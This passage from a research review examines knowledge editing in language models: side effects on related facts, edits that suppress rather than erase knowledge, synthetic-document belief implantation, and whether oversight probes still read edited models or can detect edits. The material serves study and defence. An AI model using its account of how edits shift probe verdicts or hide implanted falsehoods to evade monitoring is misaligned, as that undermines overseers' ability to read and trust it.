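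To test editing, the researchers fine-tuned a single MLP layer to change a woman's husband to a different one from the same family. Both kinds of model learned the new husband, but the models with bilinear structure also tended to update facts that followed from the change, such as who was now the children's father, and they preserved unrelated facts better. Across models, the accuracy of the matrices before editing explained about 94% of the variation in how well edits spread to implied facts (R² = 0.939).

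That figure may overstate the link. The models fell mostly into two groups, those that learned to infer missing facts and those that didn't, and a large gap between two groups can produce a high correlation by itself. It is also unsurprising that a model which can infer a father from other facts before an edit can do so afterwards. Still, the result helps explain failed ripple effects, which shattering explains poorly. Some models may never have learned the connections along which a change should spread.

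The result also makes it puzzling that edits wrecked Nishi's toy model, which had learned its rings and could infer unseen facts. Edit location probably isn't the reason, because in both studies the researchers could edit layers that come before the structure is clearest. Kim's edits spread best from layers 1 to 4, while the structure was strongest in layers 6 to 9. But Kim's models had 896 dimensions instead of 24, so they were less crowded. Their families were also small and separate, so no edit could move a person far, and the researchers stopped each round of fine-tuning as soon as the model had learned the new fact well enough. Any of these differences could explain why Kim's edits did less harm.

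The main experiments measure the bilinear structure before editing, so they don't show whether successful edits preserved it or failed ones broke it. Kim and his co-authors also note that they haven't established whether large pretrained models contain such a structure.

### ManiEdit: a method built on the idea

*ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct use of the shattering paper. It cites the paper for the claim that disrupting a model's learned geometry can impair its general abilities, and bases its editing method on that claim. The method is meant to teach a model long passages of text one after another without making it forget earlier ones.

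ManiEdit describes the model's knowledge as a manifold and an edit as moving a small region of it. Ideally, the region for the edited text moves to its new position and everything else stays in place. To get close to this, ManiEdit chooses which parts of the text to edit, limits the effect on the model's original knowledge, and tries to protect earlier edits.

The limit on side effects uses Σ, the average of kkᵀ over ordinary inputs, where k is a key vector. Its principal directions ψⱼ have energies λⱼ, which are large for the directions that keys commonly occupy. If Δ is the change to the weight matrix, the penalty is

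||ΔΣ^(1/2)||² = Σⱼ λⱼ ||Δψⱼ||²

where the Σⱼ on the right means a sum over directions. A change along a common direction costs more than an equal change along a rare one. The penalty also equals the average of ||Δk||², the squared change in the layer's output on ordinary inputs.

For a single fact, ROME already minimizes this penalty when it inserts the new value, because Σ is the same kind of matrix as C in ROME's formula. ROME still broke the rings in the toy model, so minimizing the penalty isn't enough to prevent shattering. Unlike R(D*), the penalty counts a uniform shift of all the representations.

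ManiEdit differs more from ROME in its choice of keys. It looks for points in the text whose keys have a high leverage score, kᵀΣ⁻¹k, which means that they lie far from the keys of ordinary text. The lowest possible penalty for a given change in value is the squared size of that change divided by the leverage. For example, if one direction has energy 100 and another has energy 1, a key of length 1 has leverage 0.01 along the first and 1 along the second. The minimum penalty for the same change in value is then 100 times as large for the first key.

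Rarely used directions are fragile in Ren's theory but the safest place for a change in ManiEdit. These ideas don't necessarily conflict, because ManiEdit's directions describe the input to the edited matrix and Ren's describe the output activations. A change along a rarely used input direction has little effect unless an input points that way, while even a small change along a rarely used output direction can exceed the usual signal there.

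To protect earlier edits, ManiEdit keeps a matrix P that sends all their keys to zero. At each step t, it solves

minimize ||(W + ΔP)K − V*||² + λ||ΔΣ^(1/2)||²

where W is the current weight matrix, K holds the new keys, V* holds the values they should produce, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A change of the form ΔP has no effect on earlier keys. However, the method then adds Δ to the weights instead of ΔP, a choice the authors defend in an appendix. In general, Δ does affect earlier keys, so the protection is approximate. Each edit also removes some directions from P, which leaves less room for later ones.

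Liu and colleagues made up to 500 edits, one at a time, to Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and compared the models' answers with the target texts. ManiEdit scored best on 20 of 24 measures. On one benchmark with Llama, it scored 76.2 for similarity of meaning, compared with 62.4 for the strongest competing method, MOSE, and 2.0 for MEMIT.

General abilities also held up well. After 500 edits to Qwen, accuracy went from 93.8% to 94.2% at classifying sentiment, from 83.6% to 82.5% at judging grammar, and stayed at 76.5% at recognizing paraphrases. The paper reports changes within 1–2% on most of the six tasks tested. In the main comparison, two of the three rival methods fell almost to zero after 100 edits. The third, MOSE, had declined substantially by 200 edits but approached zero only by 500, so the paper's claim that all the baselines collapsed within 100 to 200 edits is slightly too strong.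 All three tasks in that comparison have two possible answers, so a score near zero probably means that the model had stopped giving usable answers.

These results are good for such a difficult setting, but none of the six tasks is a dedicated test of mathematics or code, where Kwon and colleagues found that editing did the most damage.

ManiEdit's success is only weak evidence for the shattering hypothesis. The main experiments don't measure whether the method preserves the arrangement of related entities, or whether that arrangement breaks in the models that collapse. ManiEdit also limits how much the layer's output changes and reduces interference between edits, and both should help even if shattering is only a by-product of the damage.

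## What does it imply for safety edits and for oversight that reads a model's internals?

Nishi and colleagues think that nobody should readily trust an editing method at scale if it fails in a world as simple as theirs, and that the field may have to rethink locate-then-edit. They name retrieval, lifelong editing (methods built for a long stream of changes) and fine-tuning on synthetic documents as promising alternatives. They make no claim in the main text about removing dangerous knowledge or about oversight, so any implication for those uses is an inference, based mostly on other people's experiments.

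Someone correcting a fact wants the model to use the new answer and may not mind if traces of the old one survive, but removing a dangerous fact requires that even a determined person can't recover it.

### Correcting a fact

Asking a model about an edited fact is a weak test of the correction, because locate-then-edit methods change the weights specifically to produce the right answer. In the toy model, corrective edits reduced recall elsewhere by about 22 points.

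Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, saw a similar loss in GPT-2 XL. They continued each edit until it succeeded, then tested 100 other facts that the model had recalled with confidence. None shared a subject, relation or answer with the edits, yet recall of them fell from 100% to about 80%. Editing may not explain all of this loss, because recall was about the same with every editing method and when Wen and Zhang fine-tuned the model without editing it first. Perhaps a fifth of the facts were so fragile that almost any change to the weights would stop the model from recalling them.

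If shattering is real, a correction needs at least four further checks:

- Related facts, including facts about the entities closest to the edited one.
- Inferences, such as reversed facts and chains of two relations.
- Unrelated abilities, especially mathematics and code, where Kwon and colleagues found the most damage.
- The geometry of related entities before and after the edit, using plots or a count of how many neighbors each entity keeps as well as R(D*).

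The first three checks matter most because they measure what users would notice. The geometry check is worth the effort only if it warns of damage that the others miss, and the toy study doesn't show that it does.

### Removing a fact

An edited model can stop giving its old answer but still retain it. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to ordinary questions but returns to the old one in certain contexts. They tested seven editing methods on three Llama and Qwen models by adding text related to the old answer before the question. On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit had inserted every new fact in one test set, but one kind of added text brought back the old answer in 73% of cases, compared with 55% for ROME. Another kind brought it back in 35% of cases for AlphaEdit and 38% for ROME.

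These figures don't show how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues selected test cases in which the old answer had already returned. The added text also referred to the old answer, so the model may sometimes have copied it from the prompt. Xie and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. Switching off certain heads in later layers of a ROME-edited Llama lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36%, but those heads might have been copying the old answer from the prompt.

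*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because its prompts didn't need to mention the old answer. The researchers looked for a single set of weights in the edited layer that they could switch off to undo many different edits. For ROME, they used 3,000 edits to find the set and 1,700 others to test it. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once to find it and tested it on 1,000 different ones. They ran both tests on three models. After editing, the models preferred the old answer to the new one in at most 7% of cases. Switching off 4.5% to 15.3% of the edited layer's weights made them prefer the old answer again for 68% to 82% of the test edits.

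Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts instead of overwriting them. On their account, the edited layer produces a signal so strong that, in later attention layers, it outweighs the old fact, which other parts of the model still supply. This is plausible for ROME, which changes only one matrix. But the test facts came from the same ten relations as the training facts, so it is unclear how well the result applies to other kinds of knowledge.

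Switching off these weights also repaired some side effects. ROME edits had raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the intervention lowered it to 25.7. Some abilities that seem lost after an edit may therefore still be in the model. Holmov and colleagues didn't measure the arrangement of entities, so their results don't show whether a shattered ring would also re-form.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also undo an edit unintentionally. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) compared 254 combinations of model, editing method and fine-tuning method. In one combination, about 99% of 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J worked both before and after full fine-tuning. In another, the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 fell from 99% to 52% after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. The second test used CounterFact, a dataset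 of false facts on which an edit succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one. After fine-tuning, the old answer was again more probable for almost half of the facts.

Wen and Zhang found that edited facts were generally less durable than facts from pretraining. Recall of other known facts stayed near 80% through four kinds of fine-tuning, while many edits disappeared. Fine-tuning could therefore remove a safety edit while leaving the model's other knowledge in place.

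Together with the toy study, these results suggest that an edit can damage unrelated knowledge and still fail to remove its target. Edit distance also complicates the choice of a replacement answer. In the toy study, edits did less damage when the new answer was close to the old one, but a close answer might still help someone looking for the dangerous one. A refusal has no place on the ring, so the toy study doesn't predict how much damage it would do as the new answer.

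Methods designed for unlearning (making a model forget chosen information) might avoid this problem. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, compared AlphaEdit with an unlearning method called ReLearn, using 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. In tests with open-ended questions, they recorded these failure rates:

| Failure | AlphaEdit | ReLearn |
|---|---|---|
| Old knowledge remains | 20% | 35% |
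| Related knowledge changes when it shouldn't | 35% | 15% |
| The model contradicts itself | 30% | 12% |
| Unrelated tasks get worse | 18% | 10% |

ReLearn preserved more of the model's other knowledge but removed less of the knowledge it targeted. However, Luo and colleagues trained it to give a replacement answer, so this didn't test erasure alone. It is also doubtful that all the edits worked, since editing with ten training examples raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the target subject only to 25%, the rate expected from guessing on their four-option questions.

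Luo and colleagues also report that editing mostly preserves the geometry of the model's representations. This seems to contradict shattering, but they measured the principal directions of the weight matrices, not the distances between entities. A rank-one change can leave most directions of a large matrix nearly unchanged and still move the representations of entities whose keys it affects.

### Training on synthetic documents

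Retrieval did better than weight edits in Ren's comparison, but it can only correct a model, not remove dangerous knowledge from it, because it leaves the weights unchanged. ManiEdit kept most general abilities through 500 edits, but its tests measured how well it taught new text, not how well it removed old knowledge.

Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic described synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) in April 2025. The developer first describes a world in which the chosen fact is true. A language model then writes thousands of varied documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. The target model trains on these documents much as it did on its original data.

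In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply this method implants a belief. They taught 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 documents and as many ordinary web pages for each fact. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F. To see whether the model would use this fact without being asked about it directly, they gave it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. Models trained on the documents usually applied the false facts and defended them when a second model argued against them.

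AlphaEdit did poorly across these tests, but the comparison was somewhat unfair because Slocum and colleagues had to split each detailed story into single-sentence edits. Two of them had also helped develop SDF. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that beliefs from ordinary SDF withstand push-back better than those from a variant that ties each false fact to a statement in the prompt.

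SDF worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text. Implanting a belief also doesn't necessarily remove the old one. A Qwen model that had learned the false baking temperature mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice, but chose 450°F. That is a success if the goal is to change what the model believes, but it would be a failure if 350°F were dangerous information, because the model still wrote it down.

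SDF also has side effects. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that described AI systems with unusual behaviors and included invented entities. Afterwards, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. The average gap between the probabilities it gave to real and made-up entities shrank from 87 to 31 percentage points. Its preferences also became less consistent, and its average score on capability tests fell from 81 to 75.

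Training the same changes into the model before its post-training, and then adding them to the finished model, kept the gap at 70 points. Tagging the training documents also helped, although the model then showed the intended behavior less strongly. Slocum and colleagues used such a tag, so their models may have suffered less. Nutter and colleagues' results show that abandoning locate-then-edit wouldn't by itself protect unrelated beliefs. They didn't measure distances between related entities, though, so their results don't establish that SDF shatters representations.

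### Can a probe still read an edited model?

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Overseers can use one to look for things the model doesn't report, such as whether it represents a statement as false. Editing could make a probe unreliable in four steps:

1. The overseer fits a linear probe to the unedited model. It scores an activation x as w·x + b, and the sign of the score gives the verdict.
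2. An edit changes the activation for the same text from x to x + δ.
3. The score changes by w·δ. If that carries it across zero, the verdict changes.
4. If the property that the probe should detect hasn't changed, the new verdict is wrong.

The second step applies only from the edited layer onward, because the edit doesn't change activations in earlier layers for the same text. The third step depends on the direction in which the activations change, which R(D*) doesn't measure. As with Gupta's layer classifiers, shifting all the activations equally could make the probe label everything false while R(D*) stayed at zero. An edit could also scramble the activations at right angles to w, which would make R(D*) large without changing any of the probe's labels.

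The closest direct test concerns synthetic document finetuning (SDF), not ROME or MEMIT. Nutter and colleagues fitted probes on unmodified models, then applied them to the same models after SDF. They used AUC, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, to measure how well the probes separated statements about real entities from statements about fictional ones. AUC fell from 84 to 65 on Qwen3-14B, but only from 84 to 82 on Llama 3.3 70B.

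Both results are ambiguous. Qwen had started to treat fictional entities as real, so its probe may have been out of date or may have correctly detected the model's confusion. Llama's answers had also become confused, with the gap between real and fictional entities falling from 78 to 23 points, but its probe still separated the two almost as well as before. Either Llama still represented the difference, or the old probe missed a real change.

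Other evidence suggests that probes can survive large changes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, then applied them to later versions of those models. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUC changed by at most about 5 points on the same scale. Geometry explains much of this, because after a 30° rotation, 87% of the separation still lies along the old direction (cos 30° ≈ 0.87). The probes also responded partly to alarming wording, which would make them easier to transfer. In one test set, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

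Cheng, Youssef and colleagues found that fine-tuning moves activations more than editing does, so probes that still work after fine-tuning might also work after most edits. But an edit concentrates its change on one entity and others with similar keys, so a probe could fail on those entities while its average accuracy stayed high.

Where a probe reads the model may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship transferred well from base models to their post-trained versions at positions within the text, but less well where the model forms its answer. Nishi's rings also appeared at the last position before the answer, so probes that read there may be at greater risk.

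To settle the question for locate-then-edit methods, researchers could fit probes on an unedited model and freeze them, then edit the model with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit at several edit distances. They could test the frozen probes separately on the edited entity, its neighbors and unrelated subjects, using statements whose truth the edit shouldn't affect. They could also fit new probes on each edited model. If a new probe works where the old one fails, the information is still there but has moved. If both fail, the model may have lost it. Comparing the old probes' errors with shattering, R(D*), and with the shift along the probe's direction, w·δ, would show whether shattering predicts the failures or only the shift does. Random weight changes of the same size would serve as a control.

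### Can internals reveal an edit?

Edits can also leave traces that help overseers. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to tell edited facts from unedited ones in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using last-layer activations and next-word probabilities. With only 126 training examples, the classifiers detected ROME and MEMIT edits with F1 scores of 74% to 98%, compared with about 50% for guessing. (F1 combines the share of edits found with the share of flagged facts that were edited.) Scores were lower, at 54% to 81%, for two methods that use a second network to compute the weight changes.

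The classifiers also worked on instruction-tuned versions of the two models, so an overseer wouldn't need examples of edits from the exact model under inspection. But Youssef and colleagues assumed that the overseer knew the editing method, and they trained the classifiers on edited models, so their results don't show that a probe fitted before an edit stays accurate. The classifiers may also be detecting mostly the models' unusual confidence in edited facts, not distorted geometry. Holmov and colleagues suggest that edits are detectable because they share a mechanism, in which a strong signal dominates later attention layers. When they switched off selected weights during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so this method might help protect a model against malicious edits.

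More deeply implanted facts may be harder to detect. When Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on models that had undergone SDF, the probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. The probes may have worked correctly, since they detect what the model represents as true, whether or not it is. The researchers then trained probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from genuine facts. These found most of the falsehoods but missed all the invented events set after the model's training data ended and three of the five plausible ones set before.
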